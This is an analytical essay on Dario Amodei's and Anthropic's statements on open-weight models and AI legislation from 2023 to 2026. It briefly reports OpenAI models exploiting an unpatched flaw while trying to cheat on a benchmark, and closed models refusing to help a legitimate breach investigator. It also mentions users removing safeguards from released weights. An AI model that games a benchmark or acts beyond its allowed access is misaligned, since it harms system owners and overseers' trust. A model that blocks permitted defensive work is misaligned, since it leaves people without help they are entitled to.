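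Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for misuse and misalignment before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The industry proposals he cites with approval would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also thinks testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He mentions, as a hopeful sign, research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open-weight models safer.

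He describes mandatory testing as "close to a consensus", which was partly true. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for it the week before, and Hassabis had his own plan. But Forlini reported that the framework the Trump administration was about to release was technically voluntary, and Sacks had been attacking the idea of federal approval.

Amodei had objected that an American ban could not stop criminals from downloading Chinese weights. His testing proposal has the same weakness, because an American test could not stop a Chinese lab from posting them. He recognises this and says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks an agreement may be possible on biological weapons, since China has reason to fear them too. Until one exists, his main remedy for misuse would apply to American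 developers but not to the labs that made the strongest open models.

### Where Amodei and the signatories disagree

Amodei says he agrees with much of the letter. He accepts that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. He also endorses the targeted legal and commercial frameworks the signatories favor for distillation, calling them "the same measure" he had proposed. But he and the signatories may mean different things by "targeted". The signatories wanted to protect an ordinary technique from sweeping rules, while Amodei wanted the government to deter foreign labs.

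Amodei does not agree that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" or that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He considers the opposite at least as likely in each case.

Amodei rejected stronger claims than the signatories had made. The word "necessarily" is his. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. They also wrote that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, which is a weaker claim than saying that defenders gain more. But he was still right that the signatories needed something close to the stronger claims. A safety argument against prohibition has to show that openness does more good than harm, and a list of its benefits to defenders doesn't show that.

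Each side is partly right about safeguards. Outside researchers can study an open model's weaknesses in ways that a closed service does not allow, and this can help them design protections. But keeping those protections in place is harder. A footnote to the post quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on how easily users can remove safeguards from released weights and share the altered copies. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also weak here, because nobody can read through a model's trillions of numbers and correct a fault the way a programmer can with source code.

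### Attackers and defenders

The signatories discuss defence almost entirely in terms of cybersecurity, but Amodei responds with a concern about biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

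The example is strong because attackers and defenders face different obstacles. If knowledge is the attacker's main obstacle, a model that supplies it removes most of the difficulty. Defenders also need knowledge, but they then have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate millions of people, and giving every laboratory the same model would not speed up those steps proportionately. But Amodei presents this as a worry about future models, and the body of his post offers no evidence that any existing open model could give an attacker this much help. Growing and handling a dangerous virus also takes practical skill, and the danger depends on how much of that skill a model could replace.

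Software is different because a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly and send the repair to everyone. The Hugging Face breach that July is the best evidence for the signatories' position. According to Axios, OpenAI's models exploited a flaw that nobody had yet patched while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When closed models refused to help, Hugging Face used the open model GLM 5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, The Next Web reported.

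The safeguards on closed models hindered a legitimate defender who needed help urgently, because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one. Nvidia concluded more generally that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own machines are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

The breach doesn't settle which side gains more, however. GLM 5.2 was useful because it would work on malicious code without refusing, but it would do the same for a criminal. It also helped after the intruders were already inside. A closed lab could have met the need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. Anthropic did something similar in Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models without handing over the weights. That works only for organisations a lab has approved before an emergency. Keeping weights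 private also didn't prevent this attack, which came from a closed developer's models.

The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June supplied more evidence that defenders need access. The Next Web reported that three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter demanding that the government reverse its order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Because they wanted a closed model back on sale, their letter supports wide access to strong models but offers little evidence about whether users should hold the weights.

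The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains why wide access might favour attackers even in software. A defender has to protect every part of a system, while an attacker needs only one weakness and can reuse a working attack indefinitely. If models could reliably find flaws and write malicious code by themselves, publishing their weights would remove nearly every technical control. The firm treats whether current models can do this as a separate question, and calls the public evidence incomplete.

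Timing may matter more than a permanent advantage for either side. A study by the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. This gap gives Amodei an argument for controlling access to frontier models, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model of similar ability. But a few months is a short time for a hospital or a small company to repair its systems, and organisations without access to the closed models do not get that head start.

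Amodei says rigorous testing before release should answer such questions. Tests can show whether a model can find software flaws or help design a pathogen, and without that information the argument is largely guesswork. Even with test results, officials would still have to judge for themselves how quickly hospitals will install fixes, how many defenders will use the model well, and how many attackers would have found another tool.

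### The wording of the denial

Amodei words his denial in three ways. Near the top of his reply, he says Anthropic has never advocated "a ban on open-weights models". In the passage on distillation, he says a "blanket ban" is not the right remedy and that the company has not called for one. In his summary, he writes that Anthropic has not advocated and is not advocating a ban on open-weight models "as a category".

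The opening version is the broadest. It comes right after sentences about barring American companies from Chinese models, so a reader would naturally take it to cover that measure as well as a categorical ban. The summary is narrower because it is compatible with a rule against models from one country or models above a certain level of ability.

There is an innocent explanation for the narrower wording. Amodei wants mandatory tests, and tests with legal force could block the release of a dangerous open-weight model. He could hardly ask for those tests while promising to oppose every ban on such a model. On this reading, "as a category" describes his policy more exactly.

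Amodei's denial still does not cover several measures. He rejects a ban on business use of Chinese models, but he does not say in the body of the post whether Washington should put Moonshot on the Entity List or impose the sanctions that Bessent had threatened for distillation. He asks only for "policy interventions to deter this behavior". Either penalty could prevent many American companies from using K3, even without a rule about open weights.

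Amodei mentions the reports about officials and the accusations against Anthropic, but not The New York Times' report on the company's lobbying, which had appeared two days earlier. He does not say whom the company met, what it told them or whether it proposed a remedy. The Times report and his denial can both be true. When Axios asked Anthropic for comment that week, the company pointed to the post.

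### First reactions

Reporters interpreted Amodei's reply differently. Bloomberg grouped him with Huang as Silicon Valley leaders who had warned against a crackdown on open-weight AI. Forlini thought he had "subtly undermined" the industry letter by focusing mostly on chips, distillation and testing. The Decoder concluded that he did not oppose open weights in principle, and credited him with some consistency because he had also warned about his own company's models. According to Axios, he wanted Washington to regulate the chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become.

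These readings are compatible, because Amodei opposed the measure the signatories feared most but proposed others that many of them had reason to dislike. He had also declined to sign the letter, so the post did little to end the criticism. Axios described Anthropic as isolated by its principles, and said it was more openly confrontational than OpenAI even where the two companies held similar positions.

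PPC Land found a different part of Anthropic's position awkward. The company had sued the US government in March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and was now asking for mandatory tests that the same administration would presumably run. The site noted that Amodei had not tried to resolve this tension.

On 28 July, the day after his post, Amodei's name appeared on another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

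The quarrel resumed in mid-August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on the All-In podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei's long reply on X. Amodei said he favoured rules that made space for open-weight models and dealt with their particular risks. He also doubted that open models could do much by themselves to prevent the concentration of economic power, because people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them.

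Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for their long queues. He predicted long waits for approval that would handicap the United States against China. In his view, Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Kahn was unconvinced and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow many rules.

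## What Anthropic had said about open-weight models since 2023

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his past writing should already have made clear that he saw no use in bans on open-weight models. That claim is harder to support than his claim that he never advocated a ban, because not advocating a ban doesn't show readers that he opposes one.

Amodei had spoken publicly about open models since at least July 2023, when he gave US senators the warning that critics revived in June 2026. At the same hearing, he spoke much more favorably of most open models than that warning suggests. He also asked for government power over releases, which is closer to supporting a ban than the warning is.

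### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, wanted the hearing to produce "real laws, enforceable laws", so the witnesses had a clear opportunity to ask for legislation.

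Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, focused on biological weapons. He described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI models could give an attacker specialised knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could supply some of this knowledge, but unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of it within two or three years if developers did not add safeguards.

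Anthropic had added some to its own model, but he doubted that everyone would act responsibly. Bad actors could build a model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or "repurpose open-source models if powerful enough open-source models become available". This was a conditional warning about a danger he expected in the future.

Elsewhere in the testimony he was harsher. He asked the government to secure the "AI supply chain", by which he meant chipmaking equipment, chips and finished models. He wrote that finished models were vulnerable to "export" through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release". This treats publishing a model, like theft, as a way for the technology to reach the wrong people. He wanted companies developing frontier models to meet strict cybersecurity standards for storing them, but he proposed no matching rule about release.

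The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the famous remark came near the end of the hearing. Blumenthal had asked about open source and mentioned a group that had altered Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent. He and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had also written to Meta about its Llama model, which leaked soon after Meta began sharing it.

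Bengio answered first. He called himself a long-standing advocate of open source, but repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs. He wanted the government to define what counts as a dangerous system and to make sure developers evaluated future models carefully before releasing them.

Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, but he qualified it. He said open source was good in most scientific fields, and that even in AI there was room for small and medium-sized open models, whose benefits might outweigh their risks. He thought the risks were "relatively limited" even for the largest open models released by then. "So, construed very narrowly, I'm not sure I have an objection," he told the senators.

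He objected to where things were heading, saying that if developers kept publishing larger and larger models, "it's going down a very dangerous path". His reason was that after an uncontrolled release, the model is "entirely out of your hands".

Amodei drew the distinction between smaller and larger models immediately before the warning, in the same answer. Noqta, reporting on the clip's return in June 2026, wrongly presented the distinction as his "more recent framing". People who shared the warning alone made him sound hostile to open models in general, when he had just told the Senate that he was not sure he objected to any that existed.

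He suggested that developers might find ways to publish models whose safeguards were harder to remove, and that the committee should "confront the advocates" of open release with that problem and challenge them to solve it. He also said that "open source" was a misleading name for large models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He wanted senators to put the obligations of those models' developers "in a little bit of a different category" from those of small programmers. He was asking for some further restriction, but he did not say what the obligations should be.

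### Tests, recalls and "prior restraint"

Amodei came closer to supporting a ban elsewhere in the hearing, when discussing AI models in general. In his opening statement, he said that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all", with outside organisations and government security experts carrying out some of the tests. In his written testimony, he suggested that Congress could go beyond the White House commitments by mandating such tests "for all models" and requiring developers to pass them before deployment. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

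Amodei probably did not mean "all models" to include a small open model from a university, although the literal wording did. He introduced the proposal as a regime for "new and more powerful models" and told the senators the same day that smaller open models were acceptable. But he did not exempt open-weight models, so the proposal would have barred the release of a large one that failed the tests.

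Blumenthal then asked whether the law should require a way to shut down a dangerous system, and Amodei agreed. He said that ideally tests would catch every danger in advance and there would be "basically prior restraint", the legal term for a government stopping a publication before it appears. But he said tests would sometimes be wrong, so there also had to be "a mechanism for recalling things" or modifying them.

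Nobody can recall published weights, so a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out publishing the weights of any model it covered. In one afternoon, Amodei said both that recall was needed and that a model could not be controlled after release, but he did not connect the two points or ask Congress to forbid publishing such weights. These statements give critics better evidence that his policies implied a ban on the most powerful open models than the warning about a dangerous path does.

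One witness, Bengio, did propose something close to a ban. Earlier in the hearing, during a discussion of election disinformation, he said that an immediate solution was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models" and that governments could bring this about. Amodei's statement that he strongly shared Bengio's view comes from a separate, later exchange in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, in which Bengio called for careful evaluation before release. Nobody asked Amodei about the earlier proposal, and he did not comment on it.

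Hawley invited each witness to name the one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei chose testing and auditing and did not mention open models. He called for quick action because he expected biological risks to become serious in 2025 or 2026, possibly as early as 2024.

### "Red herring", July 2025

Amodei's next widely quoted remark about open models was about business. In an interview dated 30 July in the transcript (Big Technology Podcast, *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, 2025), host Alex Kantrowitz asked what would happen if Anthropic stopped investing and open models caught up, since customers could then replace Claude with something cheaper.

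Amodei complained that investors were applying old ideas about software to a technology that worked differently. People can read the code of ordinary open-source software, but "here we can't see inside the model," he said. So he thought the usual advantage of openness, that many programmers can each add improvements, did not carry over in quite the same way.

He also said that when a rival released a new model, he asked only whether it was better than Anthropic's at the tasks that mattered, not whether it was open. He did not think it had mattered that the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights. When Kantrowitz began to suggest that open models were free, Amodei interrupted to say they were not. Large models are difficult to run, so somebody has to host them on expensive computers and make them fast. Closed models were also gaining some of the advantages of open ones, because cloud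 services increasingly let customers fine-tune them. For these reasons he called open source "a red herring".

In this exchange he was, if anything, telling investors not to worry about open models. He did not warn about them or ask for any rule to restrict them.

His answer has proved only partly right as a business forecast. Kimi K3 needed hosting companies, as he expected, but several soon offered it. With a closed model, they would have needed the developer's permission. His doubts about people building on one another's work also look too strong, given that Cursor used an earlier Moonshot model.

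### Biological weapons and China, January 2026

In his July 2026 post, Amodei referred readers to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he had published six months earlier. The essay sets out the same two fears: that individuals will use AI to cause mass destruction, and that authoritarian governments will use it to seize lasting power.

Amodei argues that few individuals have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the motive to use one. People with the skill have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose, while those who most want to kill at random seldom have the skill or patience. He fears that AI will change this by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support guides someone through a computer problem. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of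 success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter protections.

He considers several objections. The one he takes most seriously is that few violent people may choose a method that is slow and could also infect them. He thinks this would be weak protection, since one determined attacker would be enough.

Amodei said people can trick any model into ignoring its training. Anthropic therefore added a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. For some models, the classifier accounted for almost 5% of the cost of answering users. He worried that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers, because no law required companies to keep them.

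He does not mention open weights in this chapter, and the dangerous users he describes "rent" their AI. But his reasoning applies even more strongly to open models. A classifier protects a closed model because the developer runs both programs. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals. If refusals alone were not enough for Claude Opus 4, they would not be enough for an open model with the same biological knowledge.

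Such a model may well have existed by July 2026. The best open models were then only months behind the best closed ones on general tests, and Opus 4 was more than a year old. General ability is an imperfect guide to biological skill, so these facts only justify testing the models. But they make Amodei's silence about K3 in the July post more surprising, because he had already explained at length why a model of roughly that strength would need protections that open weights cannot guarantee.

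Still, Amodei proposed cautious remedies in the January essay. He wanted governments to begin with transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety practices, and add stricter rules as evidence accumulated. He warned that overly prescriptive laws could impose tests that wasted time without making anyone safer, but he thought the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons might be approaching.

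On China, he first asks the United States to stop selling it chips, chipmaking tools and data centres. His chapter on authoritarian power neither proposes keeping Chinese models out of the American market nor argues against it. He also lists AI companies among the possible threats, below governments, and calls for close scrutiny of them. Supporters of open weights would see published models as an obvious check on such companies, but he does not consider that possibility there.

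### "Blocked or reversed", June 2026

Five months later, Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in software. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed to meet high safety standards.

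This was a call for a legally binding restriction, and it accompanied a formal legislative proposal from Anthropic. None of the main elements he lists distinguishes between open and closed models. As in 2023, though, an open developer could comply with only part of it, because officials can block an open-weight release in advance but cannot reverse it afterward.

Another element would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security. Amodei presents this as a defence against theft and attack, which clearly makes sense for a company that keeps its weights private. He does not explain in the list how the duty would apply to a company that intended to publish them. A regulator could exempt such a company once its model had passed the tests, or could decide that publishing the weights defeated the purpose of the rule.

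He went furthest when he said that the most powerful systems might, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Governments might then need more aggressive measures than those he was proposing. In 2023 Amodei had compared AI to cars and aeroplanes, and it was Bengio who brought up nuclear bombs. A government that regarded a model as nuclear material would be very unlikely to let anyone post its weights online.

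Even so, Amodei did not advocate a ban in this passage. He was describing a possible future, and he immediately added that policymakers should not get ahead of themselves. But the essay gave readers good reason to think he might one day support a ban on publishing the most powerful models.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Amodei's central argument about safety changed little between 2023 and 2026. Loss of control, which worried him in 2023, was still his main objection to open weights when Axios summarised his view on 22 July 2026, and he repeated it in his post five days later. He also continued to accept weaker open models, though he went from defining them by size in 2023 to defining them by what they could do in 2026.

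But his tone softened. In the 2023 hearing he described the loss of control as "clear to all the experts" and wanted advocates of open release to solve the problem. In July 2026 he wrote that open weights "potentially present a higher risk", and that testing should establish whether the risk was greater. By then Anthropic was itself working on the problem, through its research with AE Studio. The sentence about higher risk was weaker than what he had told the Senate three years before, so readers who took it as a new concession were mistaken.

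That sentence does not contradict the "red herring" remark either, because Kantrowitz had asked about competition and Amodei's answer did not concern biological attacks or safeguards. The remark also fits the part of the July post where Amodei wrote that it was "irrelevant" whether an authoritarian government's models had open weights. Both times, he was saying that people should look at a model's strength and ignore how its developer distributed it.

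The two statements are harder to reconcile on competition. In 2025 Amodei said it did not matter commercially whether a rival's model was open. A year later he accepted that open weights strengthen competition for some uses, and that a ban would protect American AI companies from that competition. A ban could do that only if open models were taking business from those companies or were likely to. He does not explain the difference in the post. He may have changed his mind as open models improved, or he may have played down the threat in 2025 because he was answering a question about Anthropic's prospects.

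Amodei's proposed remedies changed the most. In 2023 he asked for mandatory tests with the power to stop a release, in January 2026 he recommended starting with transparency, and in June he returned to mandatory tests. In his July post, he wrote that he and Anthropic had "consistently advocated" three measures, including mandatory testing. That is a fair description of his position on chips, which he had already called part of a supply chain to secure in 2023, but it overstates their consistency on testing. In his June essay, he wrote that Anthropic had earlier concluded that transparency was the right approach, because laws written too soon might miss the real dangers.

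In his testimony and the January essay's chapters on these dangers, Amodei supported controls on chips and scrutiny of powerful models, and he did not object to small open ones. Neither source included his July argument that barring American businesses from using open-weight models does nothing to stop criminals, so readers could only infer his view of such a ban from his repeated recommendations of other measures. His view on whether a government should be able to block the release of a particular open-weight model was much clearer, because he had told the Senate in 2023 that no new model should reach the public without passing its tests.

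## The laws and rules Anthropic supported

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that new AI models should have to pass safety tests before release. In 2024 California's legislature came close to forbidding the release of dangerous models, and Anthropic asked for a weaker bill. In 2025 the company mostly supported laws requiring developers to publish information. In June 2026 it returned to the idea of stopping releases.

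A developer required to publish a safety report can still post its weights the same day, but a government with the power to stop a release could keep the weights off the internet.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million to train. Meta's largest Llama model, the best-known open-weight model at the time, came out that July. It took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which was below the bill's threshold, but its successors might have exceeded it.

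A developer above the threshold would have had to write a safety plan and test whether its model could help cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This ban would have applied to both open and closed models.

Defenders of open weights objected most to the bill's treatment of modified copies. The developer had to consider what other people might do to the model after release, including training away its refusals. Wiener partly addressed this objection. Under the final text, anyone who spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computing power fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result. But removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer was still responsible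 for the modification that worried people most. The bill required reasonable care and did not make developers automatically liable for every misuse, though a company could not easily know in advance what a court would consider reasonable.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this a kill switch and said no open-weight developer could provide one. In the final version, the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, not copies on other people's computers, so it did not amount to a ban on open weights. The rule against unreasonably risky releases could still have blocked a particular model.

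Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024, offering to support the bill if it was amended. It wanted to remove most penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused harm. Companies would instead be liable for a catastrophe after it happened, and courts would consider how good their safety plans had been. Anthropic also opposed creating a new state agency to oversee frontier models. These changes would have reduced the risk that an official would block an open-weight release, but a developer could still have faced a lawsuit over a modified copy.

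Wiener accepted several of the requests. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, Amodei still described his feelings about SB 1047 as mixed. He drew on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could lead the company to put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turned out to matter very little. He wrote that a company could change such a policy, but that changing a law would be much harder for a legislature.

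Critics can fairly point out that Anthropic gave qualified support to a bill that would have let California block an open-weight release. But the company's main requests made the bill milder and concerned enforcement against all developers, so an opponent of open weights would have had little reason to make them.

### The federal consultation and "targeted regulation"

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, invited public comments on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. A company that wanted restrictions could have asked for them in a comment. OpenAI submitted one, but it is unclear whether Anthropic did, and Amodei does not mention an Anthropic comment in the body of his July 2026 post. In July 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights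 at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

Anthropic's October 2024 essay *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months and to require developers to publish safety policies, with incentives to make those policies good. Responding to the question of whether such rules would harm open-source AI, the company said that regulation should depend on measured risk, and should favour or disfavour open-weight models only where uniform tests showed that they were less or more dangerous. It also said that developers should address risks specific to open weights, such as users' ability to fine-tune a model on any data they like.

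Amodei took almost the same position in July 2026, when he wrote that testing should establish whether open models are riskier. The 2024 essay is good evidence that he did not invent this position in response to the criticism over Kimi K3. It also shows that Anthropic expected to treat open and closed models differently in some cases, since an open-weight developer might have to deal with dangers that a closed one could control.

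### The transparency laws

In July 2025 Anthropic published a proposal for a national transparency standard. It suggested covering companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. These companies would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of each model's tests, and would face penalties for lying about their compliance. The main duties didn't depend on whether a company published its weights, and none of them let the government stop a release.

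California passed a law along these lines that September. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major lab to endorse the bill. In its endorsement, the company called the computing threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it could miss some powerful models.

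SB 53 applies to open-weight developers. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. But legislators evidently had such releases in mind when they wrote the security rules. Developers must explain how they protect "unreleased" model weights, so a company that plans to publish its weights has to protect them only until then.

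New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the first version forbade developers to release a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Universities belonging to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, joined the campaign against the bill. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that the company had not taken an official position, but that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

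Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that removed the ban on risky releases and brought the law close to California's. Amodei includes it among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. His description fits the final act, but he should not get credit or blame for the ban in the first version, which Anthropic had not endorsed.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. No state had done this before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework and made the required disclosures. The Daily Herald reported that legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying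 who qualifies as an auditor, what an audit contains and how company secrets are protected. They also delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

Anthropic had earlier opposed another Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, because it would have protected developers against liability. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune (2026) that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required public safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. The dispute was about developers' liability after a disaster and had no particular connection with open weights.

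The California, New York and Illinois laws share "nearly identical definitions, requirements, and enforcement mechanisms", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three let open-weight developers publish their models after doing the paperwork. Compliance costs money, but small companies fall below the revenue thresholds for the heaviest duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that were close to existing industry practice had become law.

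### The proposal of 10 June 2026

Amodei wanted more than this by June 2026. Alongside his essay, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, 19 pages of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the framework's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that they would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

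Anthropic proposed that the rules cover only developers that meet two conditions. A company must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would not cover universities, most start-ups, or small companies that fine-tune or host somebody else's model.

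Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross Anthropic's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion. Developers of recent large models have typically used tens of trillions, so K3 is probably above Anthropic's threshold and below California's, although heavy computation in the later stages of training could change this.

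Anthropic's June conditions might have exempted Moonshot, the company whose model set off the dispute, even if Chinese developers had agreed to follow American rules. Moonshot's reported recurring revenue, a little over $200 million a year, was less than half of what Anthropic's revenue condition requires, so the company would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion on research or grew considerably. Anthropic suggested reviewing the conditions annually and said that a threshold based on a model's abilities might eventually make more sense. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei asked for tests of all sufficiently capable models, wherever they came from.

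Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results whenever they released a significantly more capable model or weakened its safeguards, and a broader risk report at least every six months. They would also have to start hiring independent evaluators within six months of the law's passage.

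An evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and be able to question its staff. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the danger. Because few organisations can do this work, Anthropic suggested public or pooled funding and perhaps a licensing system. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic thought a government agency might eventually take over the evaluations.

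Amodei's descriptions make the framework sound more like a checkpoint before release than it is. In his essay he compared the system to aircraft certification, and in July he asked for tests "before release". Under the framework, developers would test their own models and publish the results at release, but the independent evaluator would review the company's latest risk report on a regular schedule. Anthropic did not recommend that an outsider approve each model before release.

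### How the government could stop a model

Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Its framework recommends duties such as testing and disclosure, along with fines that rise with a company's global revenue. It is less definite about how to block or deter deployment, listing "possible approaches" that policymakers could combine or begin with in a lighter form.

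In the main approach, an agency would read the companies' reports and the independent evaluations and look for any of four violations: the developer failed to complete or publish a required document; its evaluator was unqualified or too closely connected to the company; the evaluator had too little time or access; or either the company's assessment or the evaluator's found that the company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards in place.

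The agency could then seek a fine, or an order forbidding the developer to deploy further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on the use of a model already in circulation. Of these remedies, only the order against deployment could prevent the release of an open-weight model. Such an order would usually follow trouble with an earlier model, but it could also come before any public release, because the risk reports would cover unusually dangerous models that a company was using internally.

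The third remedy would be far less effective against an open-weight model, because other people would keep their copies. A regulator who knew this might well be more cautious about the release. The regulator would also have to decide whether refusals count as safeguards if users can train them away.

Anthropic also listed ways to prevent the agency from abusing this power. The agency might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty, except when taking temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. It might be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold all covered models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", and could not disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' abilities or evaluation record.

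That last safeguard is the best evidence in the framework for Amodei's denial. A legislature that adopted it could not easily let an agency ban a model just because its weights were open. But the safeguard is optional, and equal standards may still produce unequal results if one developer can monitor its model's users and another cannot.

Anthropic neither mentions nor exempts open-weight models in the framework, so a developer that publishes weights would face the same duties as Anthropic. The company uses the term "open-source" only in a later part about public investment, where it recommends funding the maintenance of ordinary open-source software.

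Amodei's essay left it unclear how the duty to secure model weights would apply to a company that publishes them. California had limited that duty to "unreleased" weights, but Anthropic's framework did not, though Anthropic did say that security should match the consequences of a breach. The duty to report incidents is harder to apply to open weights. It covers "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights. If a criminal retrained a downloaded copy, lawyers could dispute whether the open licence had authorised the change and whether the developer had to report it.

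These gaps seem to exist because Anthropic was thinking about companies that keep their weights private. It refers, for example, to the models a developer "serves externally", which fits a paid service better than a download. The gaps do not show that Anthropic meant to exclude open weights. But it had recognised in 2024 that open models carry risks of their own, and in the framework it left officials to work out how the rules should deal with them.

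### Massachusetts

Anthropic wanted states to act without waiting for Congress. In the framework, it argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed something at least as strong as the toughest measures the framework proposed. Terms.Law describes this as a ratchet, with each state going beyond the obligations set by the last. OpenAI wanted the states to converge on one standard, an approach its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called "reverse federalism".

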